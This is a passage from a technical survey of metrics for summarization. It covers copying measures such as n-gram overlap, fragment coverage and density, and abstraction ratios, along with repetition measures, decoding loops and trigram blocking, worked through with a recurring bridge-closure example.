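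The score also grows with the length of the summary, even if the system's habits stay the same. Consider two summaries of a 9,000-word report:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 | 600 |
| Copied share of its trigrams | 60% | 30% |
| Shared trigrams ÷ source trigrams | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The first summary copies twice as heavily as the second but scores lower because it is a third as long. A researcher who compared the two systems on the last row would wrongly conclude that the second copies more.

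The score can slightly exceed the M/N limit if the program counts every occurrence in the source of a trigram that appears in the summary. If a report uses "the department of" 30 times and the summary uses it once, the program may count 30 matches. The limit still holds approximately, because most trigrams in a document occur only once.

Dividing by the source's n-grams instead measures how much of the original text someone could recover from the summary, which might matter to a publisher. If a paper reports a "trigram overlap" of 0.05 without giving the denominator, readers can't tell whether the summary copies almost nothing or almost everything.

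### Fragment coverage and density

*NEWSROOM* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced two measures that show whether a summary's copied words form a few long passages or many short phrases, which the share of copied trigrams does not show. It also introduced a dataset of 1.3 million news articles and summaries. The summaries come from 38 publishers, date from 1998 to 2017 and average only 27 words. Editors and journalists wrote many of them for search engines and social media.

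Both measures start by dividing the output into fragments, which are passages it shares with the source. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the longest match available at each point and never reconsiders:

1. Start at the first word of the output.
2. Search the source for the longest passage that matches the output from this word onward.
3. If there is one, record it as a fragment and move to the first word after it. If there is none, mark the word as new and move on by one word.
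4. Repeat until the output ends.

Output D begins with "the bridge". The source contains "the council", "the old" and "the work" but not "the bridge", so the first fragment is the single word "the". The words "bridge", "will" and "close" are also one-word fragments. The next word, "for", is new, meaning it does not appear in the source. The full output has seven one-word fragments, one two-word fragment ("found cracks"), and two new words ("for" and "after").

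The two measures are then

- fragment coverage = sum of the fragment lengths ÷ words in the output
- fragment density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ words in the output

Density squares the length of each fragment, so it measures the average length of the fragment that each output word belongs to. A five-word fragment adds 5 for each of its words, or 25 in total, and a word outside any fragment adds 0. For output D, coverage is (7 × 1 + 2) ÷ 11, or 0.82, and density is (7 × 1 + 4) ÷ 11, or 1.0.

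| Text | Fragment coverage | Fragment density |
|---|---|---|
| A (reworded) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| B (copied) | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| C (repeating) | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| D (false) | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Reference | 0.82 | 1.18 |

Density clearly separates output B from the rest. Neither measure detects the error in output D, which takes most of its words from the source but makes a claim about two months that the source doesn't support. The reference has a higher density than output D because the correct phrase "nine months" appears in the source and "two months" doesn't.

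Coverage adds little to other measures of copying. It equals the share of single words copied from the source, because any summary word that occurs in the source counts as at least a one-word fragment. *Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports coverage, density and the ROUGE-1 precision of the output against the source, but coverage and ROUGE-1 precision can differ only in how they count repeated words. Coverage is also close to its maximum for most summaries of long documents, since a 9,000-word report contains nearly all the common words that appear in a summary.

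Long copied passages raise density sharply. If 180 words of a 200-word summary match the source only one at a time and the other 20 form one copied sentence, density is (180 × 1² + 20²) ÷ 200, or 2.9. The copied sentence makes up a tenth of the summary but contributes more than two-thirds of the density. If the same 20 words were ten separate two-word phrases, density would be 1.1.

Density has no fixed maximum. A 600-word summary copied as one continuous passage has a density of 600, while one assembled from 30 separate 20-word sentences has a density of about 20, though both copy every word. A few summaries that copy whole paragraphs can therefore make the average over many summaries high, so the median is worth reporting too.

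Grusky and colleagues found large differences between publishers. BuzzFeed's summaries, for example, rarely contained long copied fragments and often used new words. The references in CNN/DailyMail had higher coverage and density than the summaries from any publisher in their data or from the two older datasets they examined. The amount of copying in the references affects ROUGE scores. The Lead-3 baseline, which only copies, had a ROUGE-1 of 53 on the third of Newsroom with the most extractive references and 14 on the most abstractive third.

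The researchers also built artificial summaries from the fragments each reference shared with its source, leaving out the reference's new words. These summaries scored 88 ROUGE-1 on Newsroom, far above any real system, but people rated them 2.91 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 3.98 for Lead-3. Readers evidently needed the few new words to make sense of the rest.

### How much copying is right

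A low copied share is not always a good sign, because a summary should reproduce names, dates, figures and quotations exactly. In a contract or a patent, replacing "may" with "must" changes the meaning, and even a harmless-looking synonym can make it unclear what the text requires. Copied text is also usually faithful. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) found this when comparing extractive with abstractive summaries.

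Technical terms alone can account for noticeable overlap. The term "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" contains two trigrams, so a 300-word summary that uses it ten times has 20 copied trigrams, nearly 7% of its total, even if the writer copies nothing else from the source.

Papers disagree about whether more or less copying is better. Many treat more novel n-grams as an improvement, but a table of Meta's results in *Distillation of Meta’s Large Concept Models Paper* marks higher trigram overlap (OVL-3) as better. The sensible target is the amount of copying in human summaries of the same kind of document, because human writers also have to reuse names, figures and fixed terms.

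In *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026) used this approach on full biomedical articles. They took the author-written abstracts as the target and rated systems higher the closer they came to it, whether above or below. Their own system, DPR-BAG, sorts an article's paragraphs into parts such as methods and results, has a small language model summarize each part, and then combines the summaries. The other systems in the table are older models for long documents.

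| | Novel bigrams | Novel trigrams | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' abstracts | 0.495 | 0.663 | 0.743 | 6.65 |
| LED, trained on arXiv papers | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.950 | 22.70 |
| LED, further trained on these articles | 0.309 | 0.453 | 0.868 | 11.37 |
| LongT5, further trained on these articles | 0.252 | 0.379 | 0.911 | 12.99 |
| DPR-BAG | 0.397 | 0.605 | 0.894 | 4.69 |

About a third of the trigrams in the authors' own abstracts also occur in the article, so a system that shared no trigrams with the source would copy far too little. The older models copied far too much. Further training on these articles reduced their copying, but they still copied too much.

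DPR-BAG came closest to the authors' level of copying, but the measures conflict on whether it copied more or less than they did. Its abstracts had slightly fewer novel trigrams than theirs, which suggests more copying, and a lower density, which suggests less. It evidently reused more short phrases and fewer long passages. Relative to the article, its abstracts were also only about half as long as the authors', so length may explain part of the difference in density.

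The target also depends on the length of the source. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) studied one-sentence summaries that researchers had written of other researchers' papers, with only the paper's abstract as the source. The abstracts averaged 192 words, and only 5% of the trigrams in the summaries occurred in them. In the authors' abstracts that Lin and colleagues examined, 34% of the trigrams occurred in the full article. A full article offers many more phrases to match, and authors summarizing their own work probably reuse their own wording, so a target from one setting would be badly wrong in the other.

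A summary can match the human level of novelty and still use poorly chosen new words. *BLooP* (2026) therefore compares the output's novel n-grams with the reference's. Precision is the share of the output's novel n-grams that are also novel n-grams in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's novel n-grams that appear in the output. The paper's method encourages a language model to use bigrams from the source. On CNN/DailyMail, this reduced the number of novel n-grams and their recall but slightly raised their precision, so the remaining new wording was a little closer to the human writer's.

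This comparison has the usual weakness of relying on a reference. The only new words in output D are "for" and "after", which are also the only new words in the reference, so this false summary has perfect precision and recall for single words. Output A uses seven new words, none of them in the reference, and gets 0 for both.

### Abstraction scores and "hallucination risk"

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, turned the comparison with the reference into a single number. Let *c* be the copied share of a summary, S its length and O the length of the source, both in words. Their Summary Abstraction score is

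SA = 2 × S × O ÷ (S + O) × (1 − *c*)³

The first part is the harmonic mean of the two lengths, and the second is the novel share cubed. The same formula applied to the reference gives Reference Abstraction. A third score, the Abstraction Ratio, leaves out the lengths:

AR = (novel share of the output)³ ÷ (novel share of the reference)³

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An AR of 1 means the output and the reference are equally novel, and a higher value means the output is more novel. The researchers calculated all three scores for single words, bigrams and the longest common subsequence.

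SA includes the lengths of the summary and source because the ordinary novel share doesn't account for whether a 20-word summary came from 100 words or 10,000. But the correction is small. If half of the summary's words are new, SA is 4.2 for the 100-word source and 5.0 for the 10,000-word source. When the source is much longer than the summary, the harmonic mean of their lengths is close to twice the summary's length, so SA mostly reflects how long the summary is. For a 9,000-word source, a 600-word summary scores almost double a 300-word one with the same novel share, so AR is more useful for long documents.

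The paper's main text describes tests on 50 articles from XSum and 50 from CNN/DailyMail, but its abstract describes 100 from XSum. The four models tested were all several years old. The researchers labeled a summary "high risk" for hallucination (statements the source doesn't support) if its AR for bigrams was above 2. They called a ratio between 1.2 and 2 moderate risk, 0.8 to 1.2 balanced, and anything lower extractive.

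| Model | Median AR, XSum | High risk, XSum | Median AR, CNN/DailyMail | High risk, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | 0.92 | 3 of 50 | 1.44 | 22 of 50 |
| mT5 | 0.14 | 2 of 50 | 0.40 | 10 of 50 |
| BART | 0.0004 | 0 of 50 | 0.003 | 2 of 50 |
| DistilBART | 0.002 | 0 of 50 | 0.006 | 1 of 50 |

The scores distinguish models that copy from models that reword. BART and DistilBART, trained to summarize on CNN/DailyMail, took about 97% of their words from the source on both datasets, although the XSum references took only 61%. Pegasus, trained on XSum, came close to the XSum references. The models continued to copy about as much as the summaries they were trained on, even when tested on a different dataset.

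The risk labels have much weaker support, because Katwe and colleagues did not check them against human judgments of faithfulness. They reported that single-word AR correlated only weakly with ROUGE-1, at −0.28 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.10 on XSum. This shows that AR measures something different from ROUGE, but it is no evidence that AR measures hallucination.

Cubing also exaggerates small differences. An AR of 2 requires only 26% more novelty than the reference, because 1.26³ is about 2. If half of a reference's bigrams are new, an output with 64% new bigrams counts as high risk, and the balanced range is only about 46% to 53%.

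The highest possible AR also depends entirely on the reference, because an output cannot have more than 100% new bigrams. In a typical XSum reference, 83% of bigrams are new, so AR cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.83³, or about 1.75, and even a completely invented summary would count as only moderate risk. In a typical CNN/DailyMail reference, about 54% are new, which raises the maximum to 6.4. Some of the difference in high-risk summaries between the two datasets therefore comes from the references.

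In the bridge example, 80% of the reference's bigrams are new. The accurate output A has an AR of 1.95 and the false output D has 1.42, so both count as moderate risk and the accurate summary gets the worse score. AR also depends on the length of the n-grams. On CNN/DailyMail, mT5 had a median AR of 2.49 for single words, which suggests that its summaries were much more novel than the references, and 0.40 for bigrams, which suggests the opposite.

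The paper's discussion section also interprets AR backwards, saying that a model with an AR far above 1 is "far less abstractive than the reference". The output's novelty is in the numerator, so a high AR means that the output is more abstractive, as the paper states correctly elsewhere. AR might help someone choose which summaries to read first, but a high value only shows that the output has much more new wording than the reference.

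### Copying by recent language models

Lyu and Ke had five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, summarize more than 35,000 biomedical abstracts in about a sentence. All five copied more than the human writers:

| Writer | Novel words | Novel bigrams | Novel trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 46.1% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 | 39.9% | 81.6% | 92.7% |
| gpt-oss | 39.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
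| Qwen3 | 37.7% | 80.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.4% | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 73.8% | 87.9% |

About 5% of the trigrams in the researchers' summaries came from the source, compared with 7% to 12% in the models' summaries. DeepSeek-R1 was at the top of that range, with a share about two and a half times the researchers'. The models wrote longer summaries than Lyu and Ke asked for, which may explain some of the gap, since a longer summary has room for more of the paper's technical terms.

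The study also found that models occasionally copied wording from the five example summaries in each prompt. At least one summary by DeepSeek-R1 consisted entirely of trigrams from the examples. Such cases were rare, but most of the copied phrases would have counted as novel if the summaries were compared only with the source.

On news articles, larger models were closer to people in how much they copied. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) compared newly written human summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles with summaries by nine large language models, including GPT-4o. Coverage was 0.81 for the humans and 0.83 for the models, and density was 2.07 and 2.70. They also trained a small model, BART, to imitate the large models' summaries, using several methods to rank the training examples. The resulting models copied much more than the summaries they had learned from. Their density averaged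 9.32 and reached 16.34 when ROUGE ranked the examples. Their coverage varied little, staying between 0.93 and 0.97.

Models can also copy less than human writers do. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) tested summaries of conversations and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, used more new words than models that answer directly. On two of the datasets, SAMSum and DialogSum, their summaries also had lower fragment coverage. The models that answer directly were closer to the human references in both length and copying.

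### Copies with a few words changed

All these measures count only exact matches, so light editing can lower their scores sharply. If output B read "Engineers had discovered cracks in two of its piers," only one of its nine words would have changed, but the copied share of its trigrams would fall from 1.00 to 0.57 and its density from 9 to 4.4. If "its" also became "the", the two scores would fall to 0.29 and 2.4, though a reader would still recognize the sentence at once. One changed word can break three trigrams, so a system that replaced every third word would share no trigrams with its source while keeping two-thirds of the wording.

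Approximate matching helps with this. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) uses it to find where in a source a passage came from, because language models sometimes alter text they are supposed to copy. Its program accepts a match if at most 15% of the passage's words, and at most ten words in all, have to be inserted, deleted or replaced. It would match the first edited version of output B, with one change in nine words, but not the second. The researchers found that allowing more changes made the search much slower and brought little or no benefit. But they were looking for passages a model had tried to copy exactly, so a check for disguised copying might need a looser limit.

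When the source is long, a program can ignore short matches to avoid counting accidental ones. Researchers who study whether language models reproduce copyrighted text often do this. One measure in *Anchored Decoding* (2026) adds up the lengths of all copied passages of at least six words, and another records the longest copied passage. In the bridge example, the first measure gives 9 words for output B and 0 for the others. The study scores only the first 100 words of each text, which would be a poor choice for a 600-word summary because most of the copying could come later.

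Shared names can reveal a source even after thorough rewording. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested ways to recognize news articles that a language model had rewritten from other articles. Overlap in named people, places and organizations was the best or joint best single measure on every set of rewrites, and it did better than overlap in five-word phrases. But a good summary uses the same names as its source even when its wording is original, so this method can identify a text's source but doesn't measure how much of its phrasing the system copied.

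A system can also borrow the structure of a document without its phrases. A summary that reworded a report one sentence at a time, in the original order, could share hardly any trigrams with it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. It measured how closely each summary followed the order of its source, but did not count copied n-grams. On every dataset, the models followed the source's order more closely than the human writers did.

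## Measuring repetition within a summary

A summary can reword its source thoroughly and still repeat the same point. Repeated phrases are easy to count, but it is harder to decide how much repetition is normal, and hardest to recognize an idea repeated in different words.

### Why language models repeat themselves

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks the next token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Beam search develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. Sampling methods draw the next token at random according to the probabilities.

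Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that choosing the most probable words leads to text degeneration, meaning bland, incoherent or endlessly repeating text. Each time a phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, so once the phrase is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding repeats it indefinitely. The researchers had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens, and counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

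| How the text was written | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.36% |
| By people | 0.28% |

Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, here 95%. Holtzman and colleagues considered repetition a smaller problem in summarization, because the source limits what the model can write next. Still, the model has more chances to start repeating itself in a summary of several hundred words than in a one-sentence summary.

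Researchers disagree about why models repeat themselves. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute this to the training data. They found that models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and that loops became much rarer when training partly hid repeated words from the model. Others look for the cause in copying circuits that form inside a trained network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that no one had compared the two explanations on a broad set of independently trained models.

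Loops still occur in recent models. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested two small open models with default settings. Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of its texts when asked for ordinary prose and in 21% when asked for structured text such as lists and records. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. A summary in bullet points may therefore be more likely to loop than one in paragraphs.

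Chen and Wang also explain why nucleus sampling sometimes fails to end a loop. If sampling is limited to the top 90% of probability and the next word of the loop has a probability of at least 90%, the model can only draw that word. They fed 11 open models passages repeated up to 200 times. Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of the passages reached the point where the model could not leave the loop. None did when the model could draw from its whole vocabulary.

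Reasoning models loop more than models that answer directly. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. With little or no randomness in sampling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. Several models that answer directly rarely looped. A repetition score for the summary will not detect a model that gets stuck in its reasoning and never reaches the summary.

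### The repetition rate

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, measured repetition with a formula that many later papers use:

repetition rate = 1 − distinct n-grams ÷ all n-grams

The 12 words of output C contain nine 4-grams, but only four are distinct: "the bridge will close", "bridge will close the", "will close the bridge" and "close the bridge will". The repetition rate is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56.

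| Text | Single words | Bigrams | Trigrams | 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reworded) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (copied) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (repeating) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| D (false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula counts the first occurrence of each n-gram as distinct, so a text that only repeats itself can have a rate of only 0.56. The rate gets close to 1 only in a long loop. If a text of *m* words consists of one phrase of *L* different words repeated over and over, the rate is 1 − *L* ÷ (*m* − *n* + 1). Forty copies of "The bridge will close" would score 0.97.

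Other programs count every occurrence of a repeated n-gram, including the first. All nine 4-grams in output C are repeated, so its score would be 1.00. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses a weighted version of this count. Without a formula, "repeated 4-grams" in a paper could refer to either count.

Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue articles by 100 tokens. The repetition rate for 4-grams was 0.44 with greedy decoding and 0.52 with beam search, compared with 0.006 for the human-written text. A 100-token passage contains 97 of these, so the human writers repeated fewer than one per passage on average.

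The rate also rises when sentences repeat a pattern. One of the model's continuations listed a basketball player's honors in sentences that differed only in the date and the award. Its rate was 0.28, compared with 0.79 for a continuation that kept repeating "We're going to crash".

### Why ROUGE reacts weakly

Repeating a sentence usually lowers ROUGE precision, because ROUGE limits the credit for repeated n-grams. Repetition cannot lower recall, because the output still contains everything that matched before. Lin's original ROUGE-N measures only recall, so it does not penalize repetition.

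Suppose an output and its reference each have 300 words and share 135 of them, giving a ROUGE-1 score of 45. The system then repeats one of its 20-word sentences. If none of the repeated words match additional words in the reference, the score falls to 43.5, the same as if the system had added 20 irrelevant words. But some probably will match, because the reference may use "the" or "of" more often than the output did. If 5 of the 20 match, the score rises slightly, to 45.2. If the output had no repeated 4-grams before, its 4-gram repetition rate rises from 0 to 0.05.

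Repetition costs more when it takes the place of something useful, as it did in an experiment by See and colleagues. Their summarizer, the pointer-generator, could either choose a word from a fixed vocabulary or copy one from the article. At each step it gave every source word a weight, called attention, with the weights adding up to 1. It also computed a number *p* between 0 and 1 that set the balance between the two options:

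probability of a word = *p* × its probability in the vocabulary + (1 − *p*) × total attention on that word in the source

Copying let the model reproduce rare names correctly, but the model often repeated itself. In a summary of a tennis report, two consecutive sentences ended with "before getting a scare from 21 year-old austrian dominic thiem". The summary has 49 words, and the repeated ten-word phrase gives it a 4-gram repetition rate of 0.15.

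See and colleagues reduced the repetition with a coverage mechanism. (This "coverage" is unrelated to fragment coverage, and it does not measure how many of the source's main ideas a summary includes.) The model keeps a running total of the attention each source word has received and uses it when deciding where to look next. Training also adds a penalty for returning to the same place:

coverage loss = sum over the source words of min(attention now, total attention so far)

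If a source has three words and the model's attention to them at the first step is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, repeating those weights at the second step gives a loss of 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1. If the model instead moves on to the second word, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is only 0.3. When the researchers supplied the running total without this penalty, repetition did not noticeably decrease.

Adding coverage reduced the many duplicate n-grams in the summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles to about the number found in the human references. ROUGE-1 rose from 36.44 to 39.53 and ROUGE-L from 33.42 to 36.38, presumably because new content replaced the repeats. Training with coverage took about two hours, after more than three days of training without it.

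After the repetition was fixed, the final model still reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the reference summaries. Its repetition was close to the human level, so measuring repetition alone would have missed the copying.

### Choosing *n* and allowing for length

Single words are a poor basis for measuring repetition, because any text of several hundred words reuses "the", "of" and the name of its subject. In the Wikipedia text that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already occurred within the previous 128, compared with 63% of the next words their model predicted. That gap is small compared with the one for 4-grams, which the model repeated more than 70 times as often as people did.

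Choosing a larger *n* involves the same compromise as in measuring copying, and papers often use 3 or 4. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) instead tests every *n* from 4 to 16. For each value, it finds the most frequent n-gram and the most common distance between its occurrences. It treats the text from the start of one such occurrence to the start of the next as a possible loop, and measures how much of the output is made up of copies of that passage. In output C, "the bridge will close" recurs every four words, so copies of this four-word passage cover the whole text. The score is the share of outputs in which this coverage exceeds a threshold, so it counts texts dominated by a loop and ignores scattered repeats.

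In *Focus Attention*, Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues (2021) applied a stricter test to one-sentence news summaries. They counted every summary that repeated at least one rare or content word. The share of such summaries ranged from 5.3% for the best of four models to 24.2% for the worst. This test is informative for summaries of about 21 words, but almost every good 600-word summary would fail it.

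Summary length affects the repetition rate in two opposite ways. A single duplicated sentence raises the rate less in a longer summary. If a system writes one 20-word sentence twice, it creates 17 duplicate 4-grams, which gives a rate of 0.30 in a 60-word summary and 0.03 in a 600-word one. But longer summaries also tend to contain more harmless repeats, which raise the rate. A 300-word summary that mentions "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" ten times also has a rate of 0.03, though a reader would object only to the duplicated sentence.

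The repetition rate also depends on how a program divides text into units. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) measured ten Japanese novels in their normal script and again in a purely phonetic one. The average bigram repetition rate was 0.60 in the normal script and 0.78 in the phonetic one. Such rates are ordinary for a novel, though they would be alarming in a short summary.

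In *Systematically Exploring Redundancy Reduction in Summarizing Long Documents*, Xiao and Carenini (2020) used a measure that tries to correct for length:

normalized inverse of diversity = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of words)

Entropy measures how evenly a text uses the words in its vocabulary. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of words, when every word is different. The score is 1 minus the text's entropy divided by that maximum, so outputs A, B and D, which repeat no words, score 0. Output C has 12 words and uses four different words equally often, so its entropy is log 4 and its score is 1 − log 4 ÷ log 12, or 0.44.

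For source documents, the measure gave 0.205 for CNN/DailyMail articles, which average 823 words, and 0.267 for arXiv papers, which average 6,081. Xiao and Carenini conclude that long documents are more redundant, which may well be true, but the measure doesn't fully correct for length. Writers introduce fewer new words as a text goes on, so its entropy levels off while the logarithm of its length keeps growing. The score would therefore rise with length even if the style stayed the same.

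As with copying, it is safer to compare a summary's repetition rate with that of human summaries of the same kind and about the same length. If the lengths differ, a program can calculate the rate in windows of, say, 100 words and average the results, but it would miss a sentence repeated five paragraphs later.

### Forbidding repeated trigrams

A developer can make the trigram repetition rate zero without improving the model by using trigram blocking, which Paulus and colleagues introduced. Before the model chooses each word, the program rules out any word that would complete a trigram already in the summary. After "The bridge will close. The bridge", for example, the model can't write "will". The rate for longer n-grams is also zero, because any repeated longer n-gram contains a repeated trigram.

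A model with trigram blocking can still repeat an idea in different words. In this version of output C, all 13 trigrams are different, but the last two sentences add little to the first: "The bridge will close. The crossing will shut. Nobody will be able to use it." A system with blocking has a repetition rate of 0 because of that setting, so a paper that reports repetition should also state whether blocking was on.

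Extractive systems use a similar rule, skipping any sentence that shares a trigram with one they have already selected. Trigram blocking has only a modest effect on ROUGE. *A General Contextualized Rewriting Framework for Text Summarization* (2022) found that turning it off lowered an extractive model's scores by 0.59 points on average, and those of BART, which writes its own sentences, by about 0.1.

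Blocking can harm summaries of technical documents. Xiao and Carenini call it too crude for scientific papers, where even reference summaries repeat terms of three or more words. A system that has written "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" once can't repeat it, so it must abbreviate it, reword it or pick another sentence. *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (2021) warns that blocking helps on CNN/DailyMail but may lower performance on arXiv and on PubMed, a dataset of medical papers.

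Xiao and Carenini instead have the program choose the sentence with the highest value of

λ × importance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to any sentence already chosen

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much importance counts against novelty. A sentence that shares a technical term with an earlier one can still get in if it is important enough. They report that methods based on this formula significantly reduced redundancy on both scientific datasets while reaching the best ROUGE scores of the time.

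Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested n-gram blocking on more recent language models. On Llama-3-70B, it lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, by nearly a point, and lowered accuracy on tests of general knowledge and grade-school mathematics by at least ten percentage points. The paper proposes a rival method, DRY, which makes a word less likely if it would extend a repeated passage, with a larger penalty for longer passages. It reports no such losses with DRY, but Chen and Wang, testing other models, found that DRY lowered scores on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Solving a mathematics problem often requires repeating an expression, much as summarizing a budget report requires repeating names and amounts.

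Penalties on single words cause odder errors. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus" under a strong penalty.

Readers don't necessarily prefer the text with the lowest repetition rate. Welleck and colleagues trained a model to give repeated words a lower probability, which brought its 4-gram rate to 0.013. They compared it with a standard model whose rate was 0 because it used 4-gram blocking. Language researchers preferred the first model's text 74% of the time, and crowdworkers preferred it 60% of the time, though the crowdworkers' result was not statistically significant. The models also differed in other ways, but the comparison doesn't support treating zero as the ideal.

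### The same point in different words

Repetition of ideas can come before repetition of words. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that repeatedly worked out that each two-letter word in a puzzle was a sorted pair, then got stuck writing one statement endlessly. An n-gram count would mainly detect the second stage. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found loops of digits in every type of model, but loops of whole statements mainly in reasoning models.

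A simple way to measure repetition is to compare every pair of sentences in a summary. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) averages the ROUGE-L score over all pairs and keeps only summaries that average below 0.2 in its dataset. Output C scores 1.00. The reworded version, with "The crossing will shut", scores 0.29, which is still over the limit even though its sentences share only the words "the" and "will". A summary that makes three different points, "The bridge will close. The council will pay. Work will start in May.", scores higher, at 0.31.

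Averaging over sentence pairs also hides repetition in long summaries. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, so one duplicated sentence adds at most 0.005 to the average. The highest score of any pair would be more useful for finding the duplicate.

*Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) compares the meanings of sentences instead of their words. This method should count "close" and "shut" as similar, but it may also give a high similarity score to two sentences that report different facts about the same subject, as neighboring sentences in a good summary often do.

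Other researchers use a language model to measure repetition. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) has a model rate repetition between paragraphs from 0 (almost everything repeated) to 4 (almost nothing), counting paraphrases as well as copied text. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a model counts the different main statements in a set of short summaries. If three summaries all make the same point, only a third count as unique, so redundancy is 0.67. The researchers average ten runs because the model's count can vary, and they had people count the statements in 126 summaries as a check.

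*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) extracts the arguments from each turn of a debate and looks for the same argument in later turns. Extracting individual points seems the most promising approach for long summaries, since a paragraph may combine one repeated point with two new ones. The result depends on how finely the program divides the text. For example, "The bridge will close" and "The bridge will close for nine months" could count as one point or two.

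*Correlation Dimension* presents a measure based on a model's next-word probabilities as a test of repetition in meaning. The measure averaged 1.83 on openly repetitive texts and 6.27 on normal ones. It differed by only 5.7% between the two Japanese scripts, compared with 29.8% for the bigram rate. These results show that spelling hardly affects the measure, but they do not establish that it can detect a paraphrase, because the repetitive texts repeated their wording.

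*SEAHORSE* (2023) allows larger tests of repetition metrics against readers' judgments. It contains human ratings of 96,000 summaries in six languages, and repetition is one of the six qualities rated.

### Stock phrases across summaries

A system can use the same phrase in hundreds of summaries without repeating it within any one of them. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) looked for phrases repeated across summaries of medical evidence. Each system wrote a conclusion about a treatment from the abstracts of several studies. The dataset covers 470 reviews and ten systems, most of them built on models that are now several years old.

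The researchers counted long n-grams that appeared in more than one of a system's summaries. Reuse of ten-word runs was negligible in the human-written conclusions but exceeded 80% for some systems. Some seven-word runs appeared in as many as 70% of a system's summaries. An earlier study found similar amounts of reuse in human and machine summaries, but it counted shared runs as short as four words, and people writing about medical evidence also share many short phrases.

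Almost none of the long phrases came from the studies being summarized. Up to 90% of them occurred in the human-written summaries used to train the systems, and the systems used some up to 500 times as often as the training summaries did. One example was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A reader would take those words as a finding about a particular treatment, when the system may mostly have been repeating a stock phrase.

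Measuring repetition within each summary won't detect a phrase that a model repeats across summaries if the phrase occurs only once in each. Measuring overlap with the source won't detect it either, because a phrase that isn't in the source counts as novel. The phrase may even raise the ROUGE score, since the references sometimes use it too.

Aralikatte and colleagues used Distinct-N, which pools all of a system's summaries and divides the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of n-grams. Stock phrases and repetition within a single summary both lower the score. It also tends to fall as the pool grows, so a fair comparison needs the same number of summaries of similar length from each system. Wang and colleagues counted how many summaries contain each long phrase. This identifies the stock phrases, so someone can check whether the sources support them.

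## Why word overlap does not show that a summary is faithful

Output D gives the bridge's closure as two months instead of nine, yet it has the highest ROUGE scores of the four outputs, the same fragment coverage as the reference and no repetition. Someone looking only at these numbers would pick it as the best summary.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

An unfaithful statement can conflict with the source, as in output D, or go beyond it. If output A had added that the bridge opened in 1890, it would have gone beyond the source, which neither supports nor contradicts that date.

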